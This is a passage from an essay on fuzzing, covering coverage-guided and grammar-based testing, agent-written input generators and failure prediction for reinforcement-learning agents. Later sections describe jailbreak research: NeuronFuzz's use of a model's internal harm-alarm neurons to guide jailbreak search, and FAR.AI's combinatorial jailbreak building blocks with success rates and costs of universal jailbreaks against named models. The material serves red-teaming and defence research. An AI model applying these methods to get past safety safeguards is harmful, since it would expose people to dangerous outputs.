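*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) covers 878 projects and about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions. Fuzzing found a bug in 36% of the projects in their first session and in 20% in their second. The share fell below 5% by the 26th session and then stayed around 2%, even after thousands of sessions.

Some of this long tail must come from new bugs, since developers keep changing the code. So the tail doesn't show that a fuzzer would keep finding bugs at this rate in unchanged code, where each further bug takes exponentially more machine time to find.

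Shirai and colleagues also tested whether coverage and bugs go together. Coverage rose in 51.6% of the sessions that found a bug and 20.6% of those that didn't. But coverage also fell more often in sessions that found a bug (27.9% against 18.4%), and further exploration by the fuzzer can't explain that. A more likely explanation is that developers had just made large changes to the code, which can introduce bugs and shift coverage in either direction. The association is real, but it's unclear how strongly it supports steering by coverage, because we can't tell how much of it is due to the fuzzer exploring further.

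Finding the bugs can also take a long time. Kato and colleagues cite a study of OSS-Fuzz in which the median time from a bug's introduction to its repair was 324 days, although developers typically took only about two days to fix a bug once the service had detected it.

### What years of fuzzing miss

A checksum is a number that a program calculates from the rest of a file to detect damage. If a fuzzer alters one byte of the file, the checksum no longer matches and the program rejects it. Every altered file fails at the same branch, however promising the alteration, so the fuzzer gets no partial feedback. Engineers usually remove the check from the copy of the program they are testing, but to do this they must know the check is there and be able to edit the program.

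Some code never gets tested. In GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, a security researcher describes finding 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a widely used program for playing media, after OSS-Fuzz had been testing it for seven years. The fuzzers covered only about 19% of its code. People have to write a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to part of the software, and GStreamer had two, while OpenSSL, which handles encryption for much of the web, had 139. The researcher also blames false confidence, since developers who have enrolled a project may assume it is safe and stop checking, even if the software no longer builds and OSS-Fuzz isn't testing it.

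Writing harnesses takes knowledge that a fuzzer doesn't have, and language models can now supply some of it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities* describes how Google used a model to write additional harnesses. One of the 26 vulnerabilities found had been in OpenSSL for about two decades. The fuzzer still searched without any added knowledge, but the new harnesses let it reach more code.

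A fuzzer can also cover code that contains a bug without triggering it. GitHub's researcher describes a function in a small web server that a fuzzer executed 1,910 times without finding the bug. The function divides by a number that depends on a field in the user's request. If that field is exactly 4,312, the program divides by zero and crashes. No branch depends on the field, so a value of 4,311 gives the same coverage as a value of 7. As in the four-character program with a single comparison, coverage doesn't show the fuzzer when it is getting closer.

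The researcher's remedy is to divide the possible values of important variables into ranges and have the fuzzer treat each range as a separate branch. This creates partial feedback where the program had none. But doing this for every variable would produce far too many branches, so someone with experience has to choose the variables that matter.

Other bugs need larger inputs or longer running times than fuzzers allow, because fuzzers limit both to stay fast. One flaw in a common library appears only with an input larger than two gigabytes, while AFL normally limits inputs to one megabyte. Another took 12 hours to trigger, but fuzzers often allow each test only a few milliseconds.

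### Old bugs that a language model found

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). One had been in the video-processing program FFmpeg for 16 years. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without triggering the bug.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) explains how this was possible. FFmpeg's decoder numbers the slices that make up each video frame. It keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to, and uses 65,535 to mean "no slice". Real videos have only a few slices per frame, so this causes no trouble. But if a frame has 65,536 slices, one of them gets the number 65,535. The decoder then mistakes empty space for part of that slice and writes outside its memory.

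Coverage gives a fuzzer very little help in reaching the condition that triggers the failure. AFL puts all counts of 128 or more in one group, so it would probably not favor a frame with 60,000 slices over one with 200. All five million runs executed the same line, but hardly any of them can have tested that condition.

Mythos Preview instead found the bug by reading the source code, guessing what might go wrong, and running the program to check. A separate tool that detects memory errors acted as the oracle, and Carlini and colleagues had not yet seen it produce a false alarm. The work on FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a machine over the network. The flaw required a combination of two mistakes, one of which was normally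 harmless. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

These cases are strong evidence that an uninformed search can miss a bug almost indefinitely, but weaker evidence that only a very capable tester could have found it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and found that Mythos was clearly much better than its predecessors at exploiting vulnerabilities, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear whether Mythos was also much better at finding them, because spending on the search had risen sharply at the same time. Project Glasswing alone came with up to $100 million in usage credits.

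Epoch AI also points to curl, a data-transfer program that its maintainers had reportedly already checked with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. AISLE, a startup, says that small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had presented. Recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it, depending on how much code the model has to look through. Still, a weaker model with a large enough budget would quite possibly have found some of these bugs.

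A model of any size that reads FFmpeg's source code is using domain knowledge and full access to the target. Agents are harder to examine this way because nobody can yet work out a large neural network's behaviour from its weights as a programmer can from code.

### What could replace branches in an agent

Ordinary code coverage is nearly useless for testing a neural network. The program that runs the network does much the same arithmetic whatever the input, so a few tests execute almost every line. To steer the search, a tester needs some other record of what the agent did.

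The budget is also a problem. AFL often makes and tests about 80,000 inputs from a single seed in about a minute. For an agent that takes five minutes and costs a dollar per run, the same number of tests would take nine months and cost $80,000. A coverage signal for agents therefore has to be much more informative than branch coverage, or take much less time and money to measure than a full run.

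Agents vary from run to run, so a tester would also have to run each new seed several times to see whether the path changes, as AFL does.

#### Neurons activated

A neuron in a neural network is a unit that computes one number from its inputs. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. They searched for inputs that both increased this coverage and made several networks trained for the same task disagree. DeepXplore found thousands of errors in networks for tasks such as recognising images and steering cars, and its tests covered more neurons than the same number of randomly chosen inputs.

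But activating more neurons does not necessarily find more failures. DeepXplore also searched directly for inputs on which the networks disagreed, so the errors it found are weak evidence that coverage helps.

*TensorFuzz*, by Odena, Olsson and colleagues (2018), stays closer to AFL. It records the activations of part of the network as a list of numbers, and keeps an input if its list is far enough from all those already stored. It found inputs that made networks produce numerical errors, including some that random search failed to find. It also found inputs on which a network disagreed with a compressed version of itself. But a numerical error, much like a crash, is an ordinary software fault with a clear oracle, so finding one doesn't show whether the method would find bad decisions.

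Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the underlying assumption in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added a term to existing methods of attacking networks that rewarded inputs that activated a wider variety of neurons. Tests with higher neuron coverage found fewer defects and used less natural inputs, and the networks' answers to those inputs were more biased towards particular categories.

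One plausible reason is that a programmer usually writes a branch to handle a particular case, whereas a neuron need not correspond to any particular case. The network may spread one behaviour over many neurons and use one neuron in many behaviours, so a new pattern of activity may mean only that the input was strange.

#### States visited

For an agent that moves through a world, such as a simulated car, a tester can record the situations it gets into. *MDPFuzz*, by Pang, Yuan and Wang (2022), does this for agents that solve Markov decision processes, which model tasks where each action leads to a new state and perhaps a reward. *MDPFuzz* needs only black-box access to the agent. A statistical model estimates how likely each sequence of states is, given the sequences seen so far, and the fuzzer favours starting situations that lead to unlikely sequences, as well as runs in which the agent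 earns little reward.

In 12-hour campaigns on four tasks, Pang and colleagues compared the fuzzer with a version without the coverage model and reported that coverage helped it find more failures. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz* (2024), Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues reimplemented the method, repeated the four tasks and added three more. They also tried different settings and included purely random testing as a baseline. In most cases the version without coverage found more failures than the full method, and they concluded that the coverage model did not help.

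The simpler fuzzer's search was still guided, because it kept runs that went badly for the agent. A run in which the car nearly hits something is probably closer to a crash than one that only reaches a new state.

#### Tools called

Many agents work by calling software tools, and the calls are easy to log. The bank's loan agent, for instance, might look up a credit record, check an applicant's income and issue a decision. A tester could track which tools the agent has called or, as AFL does with edges, which pairs of tools it has called in a row. With 20 tools there are 400 ordered pairs, few enough for a tester on a modest budget to explore. If the agent issued a decision before checking the income, it would produce a new pair, and the tester could base further tests on that application.

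Like code coverage, tool coverage doesn't measure whether values are correct. The agent might call the right tools in the right order but enter an income of $400,000 instead of $40,000, and its coverage would still look perfect. No established result shows that tool coverage beats random testing, since Huo and colleagues found no accepted measure of coverage for agents.

#### Internal safety signals

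In *NeuronFuzz*, Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026) also look at neurons. They identify the few whose activity shows that a language model has recognised a request as harmful, and use these to guide a search for jailbreaks, rather than trying to activate as many neurons as possible.

Fuzzers that use only the model's replies have the same problem as a blind tester of the four-character program. If a well-defended model refuses almost every request, the replies don't show which attempts came close to succeeding. Xu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to turn the activity of the selected neurons into an alarm score between 0 and 1. The fuzzer changes the wording around a harmful request, but not the request itself, and keeps the versions that lower the score. The score is available before the model starts its reply, so the fuzzer needs a full reply only for the final check. Two other models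 judged these replies, and people decided when the judges disagreed.

On three models, Xu and colleagues sorted 4,000 test inputs by score into ten groups, and the groups with lower scores had consistently higher rates of successful jailbreaks.

They then took the method apart on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, using 100 harmful questions and up to 100 rounds of search for each:

| Feedback | Where the fuzzer changes the text | Questions with a successful jailbreak |
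|---|---|---|
| Success or failure only | Random places | 4% |
| Alarm score | Random places | 21% |
| Alarm score | Places that affect the score most | 99% |

The graded score raised the success rate fivefold, but knowing where to make changes helped even more. In the four-character program, choosing the position at random made the search only four times as long. A prompt has many more positions, and most changes to it make no useful difference.

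A fuzzer can do better than the 4% using only success and failure as feedback. In the main comparison, an older fuzzer called LLM-Fuzzer, which has a language model rewrite its prompts, reached 48% on the same target this way. It needed about 300 replies per success, while NeuronFuzz, which reached 96% in 20 rounds, needed one. The difference in time was smaller, with LLM-Fuzzer taking 134 seconds per success and NeuronFuzz taking 73.

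The fuzzer's success depended heavily on which neurons were chosen. On another model, Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded on all 100 questions with the selected neurons but on only 16 with the same number of randomly chosen neurons. A different way of ranking neurons produced a classifier that was almost as good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but the fuzzer's success rate fell to 82%. So a signal can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still guide a search less well.

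NeuronFuzz proposes new words using a language model with 149 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of GPT-OSS-20B. This model is a very weak tester in general ability, but it works with white-box access, which outside evaluators rarely get. Xu and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement by searching on two open models and sending the resulting prompts unchanged to six others that they could reach only through an online service. The best single prompt worked on 44% of the questions on average, with a range from 17% on Grok-4.5 to 85% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

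With coverage, AFL can look for new behaviour without any information about what the bugs will be like. NeuronFuzz's alarm score instead measures closeness to one kind of failure that the researchers already knew about, and they needed thousands of harmful and harmless requests to train it. A bank that wanted a similar signal for its loan agent would first have to collect many examples of bad decisions, and the search would then tend to find more decisions that were bad in the same way.

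## Generating structured inputs from a grammar

A fuzzer guided by coverage still needs some inputs that get past the target's first checks. In a program that reads structured text, such as a compiler, the first check is the parser, which works out how the parts of the input fit together and rejects anything that breaks the rules of the language. Random characters almost never pass. An English keyboard has 95 printable characters, so five random ones spell the C keyword `while` about once in 7.7 billion tries (95⁵). Böhme's machine would take about 11 seconds to make that many tries, but it would need 29 years to produce the nine characters of `while(1);`, one complete statement.

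A fuzzer can sometimes learn the rules from the parser. Parsers compare pieces of the input with the words they expect. In a doctoral dissertation, Mathis (2025) used records of these comparisons to work out valid inputs for one common type of parser. Combined with AFL, the method produced inputs containing on average 77.7% of the possible words and symbols longer than three characters. But the fuzzer has to observe the target's internals as it runs. More often, a person writes the rules down as a grammar.

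### Deriving an input

A grammar lists what each symbol may be replaced with. This one generates small sums. Symbols are in capitals, and vertical bars separate the alternatives.

```
SUM    → NUMBER | NUMBER + SUM | ( SUM )
NUMBER → 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9
```

The fuzzer starts with SUM and keeps replacing symbols, choosing among the alternatives at random, until none are left. One such derivation takes five replacements:

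```
SUM
( SUM )
( NUMBER + SUM )
( 7 + SUM )
( 7 + NUMBER )
( 7 + 3 )
```

A derivation can go on forever because SUM appears in its own rule, so practical tools limit the derivation's size. The Fuzzing Book's *Fuzzing with Grammars* uses six rules to cover addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, brackets and decimals. These rules can produce valid expressions hundreds of characters long.

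The rules also determine what the fuzzer can't produce. It can't produce 7 − 3, because no rule contains a minus sign. It also can't produce (7) + 3, although a calculator would accept it, because these rules allow nothing after a closing bracket except another closing bracket. The first omission is obvious, but someone writing a larger grammar could easily overlook one like the second.

### A grammar for a calendar agent

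The same method can write tasks for an AI agent. Suppose the target manages people's calendars:

```
TASK      → Book a LENGTH EVENT with PEOPLE DAY TIME CONDITION
LENGTH    → 15-minute | 30-minute | one-hour | three-hour
EVENT     → call | meeting | interview
PEOPLE    → PERSON | PERSON and PERSON
PERSON    → Ana | Ben | Chidi | Dana | Emil | Farah
DAY       → today | tomorrow | next Monday | on 29 February
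            | on the last Friday of the month
TIME      → at 9:00 | at noon | at 23:45 | at 2:30 in the morning
CONDITION → (nothing) | every week | in Tokyo time
            | unless someone is busy | and tell nobody else
```

One derivation gives "Book a one-hour meeting with Ana and Farah on 29 February at noon every week".

There are 6 ways to name one person and 36 ways to name two, so PEOPLE has 42 possibilities. The grammar therefore generates 4 × 3 × 42 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 50,400 tasks from only 27 options. At five minutes and a dollar per run, running them all one after another would take 175 days and cost $50,400.

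A tester rarely needs to try every possible task. Suppose the agent fails whenever a task combines 29 February with a weekly repeat. One random task in 25 has both, so 74 tasks give a 95% chance of at least one failure. If the failure also requires a particular time of day, only one task in 100 triggers it, and the tester needs about 300 tasks for the same chance. A tester typing random characters would almost never produce either combination.

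Six of the 42 possibilities for PEOPLE repeat a name, as in "Ana and Ana". Ruling them out would mean listing every permitted pair, because a rule of this kind can't refer to a choice made elsewhere. The Fuzzing Book notes that rules about meaning, even simple ones such as keeping a number between 1,024 and 2,048, are often hard to express in a grammar. Here the repeated names may be worth keeping, since a real user might make the same mistake.

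### Csmith and the C compilers

Compilers translate source code into instructions that a machine can run. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs from a grammar for a large part of the language. Over three years, they reported more than 325 new bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. They estimated that each bug cost less than $1,000 to find, including salaries. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. For example, one version of GCC mistranslated a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true.

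Csmith builds a program piece by piece. At each point it picks one of the grammar's alternatives using a probability table, and picks again if the choice isn't valid there. It then discards the new code if it fails a safety check.

These safety checks account for most of Csmith's complexity. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, such as following a pointer that points to nothing, and a compiler may handle them in any way. If a test program contains one, two correct compilers can produce different results. Csmith avoids them all, so each of its programs has only one correct result. The researchers could therefore run the same program through several compilers and treat any whose result differed from the majority's as faulty. They never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result.

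In a one-week comparison on identical machines, Csmith found 86 distinct crashes, while four other generators found between 9 and 33. The generator that found 9 can in principle produce any legal C program, but Csmith can't. Evidently, a generator's success depends heavily on which programs it produces often, not just on which ones it can produce. Yang and colleagues tuned 80 probabilities by hand to get a balanced mix of features. They found the most crashes with programs averaging 81 kilobytes, probably because more features interact in large programs.

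Adding 10,000 programs generated by Csmith to the compilers' own test suites raised the share of lines executed only from 75.1% to 75.6% for GCC, and by even less for LLVM. Many of the bugs Csmith found were therefore probably in code that the existing tests already ran without triggering them, as with the FFmpeg bug.

Unlike the other compilers tested, CompCert had machine-checked proofs that its central parts were correct. Csmith found errors in the unproved parts, and CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proofs. After that, Csmith found no mistranslations in the version under development in early 2011, despite about six years of processor time. This null result is more informative than most because Csmith had found mistranslations in every other compiler.

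### Generators written by AI agents

Csmith is a 40,000-line program written by specialists, and few testers can build one for each target. Vikram and Padhye (2026), in *Fuzzing with Agents?*, tried giving the job to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. The agent received the source code of a Java library and had up to an hour to write an input generator for it, trying out drafts in short fuzzing runs. Such a generator is a small program that makes random choices, so it can enforce rules a plain grammar can't, such as using only names it has already declared. Vikram and Padhye tested three versions of the agent, each given different feedback, on seven libraries. Each generator cost between $7.54 and $12.84 on average, and then ran for three hours.

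On four of the seven libraries, the agent's generators reached significantly more branches than generators written by people. The largest gain was 148%, on a library that compresses files. The worst result was on BCEL, a library for compiled Java programs, where the agent's generators reached 54% fewer branches. The human-written generator used BCEL's own tools for building valid files. The agent never found these tools. It wrote the files byte by byte, and BCEL often rejected them early.

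Vikram and Padhye also ran every generator with and without coverage guidance. Guidance increased the number of branches reached by an average of 40% for the human-written generators, and the gain was significant on all seven libraries. For the agent-written generators, the average gain was at most 2% and never significant. Coverage guidance seems to add little when the tester already has information about the structure of valid inputs.

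The comparison probably makes the agent look better than it is, because many of the human-written generators were simple. The one for the compression library produced only random bytes, and guidance improved its coverage by 229%. Vikram and Padhye measured branches reached rather than bugs found, and Csmith's record shows that branch coverage can be a poor predictor of bugs found.

Still, this division of labour is promising for weak testers. A capable model works on the problem for an hour, and then a program with no understanding of the problem produces inputs all day, at tens or hundreds per second in these experiments. The model also doesn't need to be as capable as the target. Listing the kinds of request a calendar agent might receive is much easier than handling them all correctly.

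### Failures outside the rules

A fuzzer that generates random characters can in principle produce any input, but it will almost never produce a valid one. Giving the fuzzer a grammar makes every input valid, but it can then never produce anything the grammar leaves out. In 2011, Csmith could not generate strings, floating-point numbers or recursive functions, so it would never have found a mistake in how a compiler translates floating-point arithmetic, however long it ran.

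The calendar grammar generates only tasks that ask the agent to book events. The agent could pass all 50,400 of them and still delete the wrong appointment whenever someone asks it to cancel a meeting.

A grammar leaves out cases its author didn't think of. If the author works with the agent's developers, they may well have overlooked the same cases, and faults are most likely to survive there. Random characters helped break Unix utilities because generating them required no knowledge of what input the programs expected, and a grammar gives up some of that advantage.

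Testers can recover part of this by altering the grammar's outputs. The Fuzzing Book recommends using these outputs as seeds for an ordinary fuzzer, which produces slightly invalid inputs that often expose faults in parsers. A tester could similarly delete a word from a calendar task or join two tasks. These changes produce inputs just outside the grammar, but they are very unlikely to turn a booking into a cancellation.

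### The same method against frontier models

FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit in Berkeley, has used what amounts to a grammar to test the safeguards of leading AI models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums:

| Category | Blocks | Role in the attack |
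|---|---|---|
| Core strategies | 23 | Carry the harmful request and can work alone |
| Augmentations | 21 | Add something around the request |
| Transformations | 17 | Change the form of the content |
| Follow-ups | 6 | Send a fixed message after the model's first reply |

An attack consists of one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up. Each of the 21 augmentations can be present or absent, so they alone allow 2²¹ combinations, or about 2.1 million. Timm and colleagues put the total number of valid attacks, which they call variants, at over 10⁸.

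They tested 1,500 of these variants. A program generated 1,000 of them, dividing the core strategies evenly and choosing everything else at random. One experienced red-teamer, a person who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, put together the other 500. The red-teamer also had to divide the core strategies evenly, but could choose the rest based on what usually works.

The researchers tested the versions of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 available between late June and mid-July 2026. They tested the models as chatbots, without tools or multi-step tasks, so the results may not carry over to agents. They prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyber. When they made each request ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini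 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none.

Trying every variant on every request would have taken more than 2 million prompts, so they tested in three stages, treating each combination of variant, model and domain separately:

1. **Eight requests.** A combination went on to the next stage if the variant worked on at least four.
2. **Twenty-four different requests.** It had to work on at least half.
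3. **All 72 requests.** A variant that worked on at least 75% of them, or 54, counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

The table counts variants that were universal in at least one domain. The first stage tested all 1,500 variants on every model, so each pool's hit rate is its count divided by its full size.

| Model | Random search (1,000 variants) | Expert-guided (500 variants) |
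|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

A random tester would need about 16 variants on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Expert-guided testing used half as many variants as random testing but found 6 times as many jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 13 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its hit rates were 12 and 26 times as high.

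Early screening probably removed few real successes, because a variant that works on exactly 75% of requests has only about a 3% chance of failing the first stage. The oracle, GPT-5.4 mini, probably removed more. On 600 human-labeled replies, it missed 23.6% of the true successes. If that rate held throughout, a variant had to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The true number of universal jailbreaks is therefore probably higher than the table shows.

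For the two models with no universal jailbreaks, the rule of three puts the hit rate of random variants below about 0.3%. As with CompCert, this result is more informative because the same tests found failures in other systems. Filters around the model account for at least part of this resistance. They blocked every unaltered request to Claude Fable 5 before the model began to answer, much as a parser rejects malformed code. Timm and colleagues attribute both models' robustness to more than a year of work on layered defences. The comparison can't separate the effect of this work from any effect of the models' capability.

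### What a universal jailbreak costs

Timm and colleagues estimated costs in two ways. The simpler way is to divide the amount spent on testing a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For random search, this gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain alone. The $58 figure counts jailbreaks that are universal in any one domain. Random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, although the announcement describes $58 as the price of an attack that works in all domains.

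These averages divide the cost among dozens of finds, while a real attacker may need only one and has to be sure that it works. The second estimate therefore imagines an attacker who tries variants one at a time in random order. The attacker screens each on eight requests, tests the survivors on about a hundred, and stops at the first that passes. The expected cost is roughly

price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried before one passes.

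The researchers then raise this figure if the successful variants are nearly identical, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten separate ideas.

On this estimate, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where neither model had a universal jailbreak. The $206 figure is for cyber and is more than eight times the simple average. An attacker who skipped the screening and fully tested every variant would pay about 5 to 11 times as much, so even a tester with no skill at choosing attacks can save a lot of money by abandoning bad ones early.

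The formula would divide by zero where the researchers found no universal jailbreak, so they replaced the zero with about 3, following the rule of three, and got a minimum cost of $14,200. This minimum is the same for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the other two models in biology, so it reflects the size of the test more than the strength of any model. All these costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

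### What expert guidance added

Random search and expert-guided search found the models weak in largely the same places. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten pairings of the two vulnerable models with the five domains by average success rate, once for each search. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. They conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively but did not uncover new kinds of weakness.

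This is encouraging for weak testers because it suggests that a low-effort random search can show a developer which domains need work. But both searches used the same 67 blocks, so they were bound to agree to some extent. An expert who could invent new blocks might have found weaknesses that no combination of the existing blocks could reveal.

Most of the expert's advantage seems to have come from choosing better blocks. The red-teamer kept reusing a small set that raised success rates, while random search also tested blocks that had no effect or made attacks worse. The researchers could measure each block's effect from the random results alone, so a tester without expertise could do the same and then draw the useful blocks more often, much as Yang and colleagues tuned Csmith's probabilities by hand. This works only if the first round produces enough successes to compare.

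The leaderboard leaves out adaptive attacks, which query a model repeatedly and change in response. Timm and colleagues excluded them because running them for every variant and request would have cost too much. Follow-up messages don't count as adaptive because their wording is fixed in advance. The exclusion matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

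## Learning where an agent fails from weaker versions of it

A strong agent may fail too rarely for a tester to learn which tests expose failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* by learning from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed much more often.

The experiments used two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. A typical fully trained humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, where an episode is one run from start to finish. Collecting 300 falls from it would take about 33 million episodes, over a hundred times as many as its training took.

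### The failure predictor

Let *x* be the situation in which an episode starts, such as the shape of the track or the body's initial pose. A failure predictor, *f*(*x*), estimates the probability that the agent fails when it starts from *x*.

During the agent's training, Uesato and colleagues recorded where each episode started, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the training procedure added to the agent's actions, and whether the agent failed. They left out data from the beginning of training, when the agent failed very often, and trained a small neural network on the rest to predict failure from the other three facts.

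The network that tested the driving agent had four layers of 32 units and took less than five minutes to train. It could not have driven the car, so it was far weaker than the agent in general ability. But this method needs the agent's training records, which outside evaluators rarely have.

### Searching for one failure

To find a failure of the finished agent, the tester repeats four steps:

1. **Draw a batch of starts** from those the agent would naturally meet. Uesato and colleagues used 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses.
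2. **Calculate *f*(*x*)** for each one, which takes very little computing.
3. **Run the agent** only from the start with the highest score.
4. **Stop if it fails.** Otherwise, draw a new batch.

Drawing new batches keeps the tester from relying on one prediction, since *f* is only an estimate and its highest value may be wrong. If *f* were exactly right, the quickest method would be to run the agent repeatedly from the most dangerous start.

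The table shows the average number of episodes needed to find a failure. Each entry is the median for five agents, with the range in brackets.

| Agent | Random testing | Replaying training failures | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | Found none | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 33 (19–56) |

For the humanoid, this cut the expected search from 77 hours to 6 minutes, or 76 minutes including the time to train the predictor.

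Replaying the starts that caused failures in training is simpler, but an agent can learn to handle those starts and still fail from similar ones. For one of the five humanoid agents, replaying every old failure found no failures. The predictor can do better because it also scores starts that no earlier version has tried.

### Estimating how often the agent fails

The tester made the humanoid fall within 33 episodes by choosing unusually dangerous starts, so the result doesn't mean that the humanoid normally falls once in 33. Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling to correct for the choice of starts and estimate the natural rate.

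Let *p*(*x*) be how often a start *x* occurs naturally and *q*(*x*) how often the tester uses it. Each failure from *x* counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) failures. If the tester uses a start ten times as often as it occurs naturally, each failure from it counts as a tenth of a failure. The extra tests and the smaller weights cancel out on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if *f* is wrong, as long as the tester has some chance of using every start from which the agent can fail.

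Choosing *q* well reduces the estimate's variance, which depends on the sum of *p*(*x*)²*f*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all starts. That sum is smallest when *q*(*x*) is proportional to *p*(*x*)√*f*(*x*). The tester can sample from this *q* by drawing a natural start *x*, keeping it with probability √*f*(*x*), and otherwise drawing again.

Suppose that 1% of poses are awkward and that the predictor is exactly right about the risks:

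| | Awkward poses | Ordinary poses |
|---|---|---|
| Natural share, *p* | 1% | 99% |
| Chance of a fall, *f* | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| √*f* | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Share of tests, *q* | about 50% | about 50% |
| Weight of each fall, *p*/*q* | about 0.02 | about 2 |

In 10,000 tests, the tester can expect about 50 falls from awkward poses. Each counts as 0.02 of a fall, so the weighted total is one fall in 10,000 tests, close to the true rate. Random testing would also average one fall in 10,000, but would often produce none or several. In this example, the square-root method reduces the variance by a factor of about 25.

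Sampling in proportion to *f* itself would give exactly the same variance as random testing. The tester would run 99% of its tests on awkward poses, and the variance would come from the rare falls from ordinary poses, each of which would count as about 100 falls.

Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time. For the driving agent, importance sampling needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 and 510,000. These savings are much smaller than those for finding one failure, because a good estimate requires sampling all the common ways of failing.

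The estimates also helped to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. The version chosen by importance sampling was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. The last version was not always the most reliable, so an earlier version isn't always weaker.

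### When difficulty and robustness multiply

Uesato and colleagues use a simple example to explain why an agent's earlier failures can be informative. In it, the chance of failure is *g*(*x*) × *h*(*θ*), where *g* measures how difficult start *x* is and *h* measures how prone version *θ* of the agent is to failure. Training lowers *h* but leaves *g* unchanged.

If an early version fails once in 100 episodes, it produces 100 failures in 10,000 episodes. A finished agent that fails once in 100,000 episodes would need 10 million to produce as many. The tester can therefore learn *g* a thousand times faster from the early version.

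The tester still has too few failures to learn *h* for the finished agent, but an error in *h* hardly matters because it multiplies every prediction by the same number. The most dangerous start stays at the top of the list, and the proportions used in importance sampling don't change.

Real agents don't follow this formula exactly. Training may remove one weakness and leave another untouched, which changes the ranking. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is insufficient if the finished agent's failures are nothing like those of its predecessors.

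### Do later versions fail in the same places?

In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked this directly by running a finished car-parking agent on 4,547 situations from its training log. The finished agent succeeded in 71 situations where an earlier version had failed, and failed in 20 where an earlier version had succeeded. The overall failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%.

These figures imply that the finished agent still failed in about 40% of the situations where an earlier version had failed, but in fewer than 0.5% of the others. Earlier failures were therefore a very good guide to where the finished agent would fail. But about three in ten of its failures were in situations where an earlier version had succeeded. Some of those successes may have been luck, and a predictor might still find these failures if they resemble earlier ones.

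Later methods make better use of the training records. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) altered situations step by step to raise the predicted risk, instead of choosing from random batches. They found 50% more failures than Uesato and colleagues' sampling method on parking, humanoid and driving agents. *DreamTest* trains a model to simulate whole episodes, including the agent's actions, and found 22% to 79% more new failures than the best earlier method on similar tasks. Each of these agents did one narrow task in a simulator, so its weaker and stronger versions were at least attempting the same thing.

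### Small and large language models

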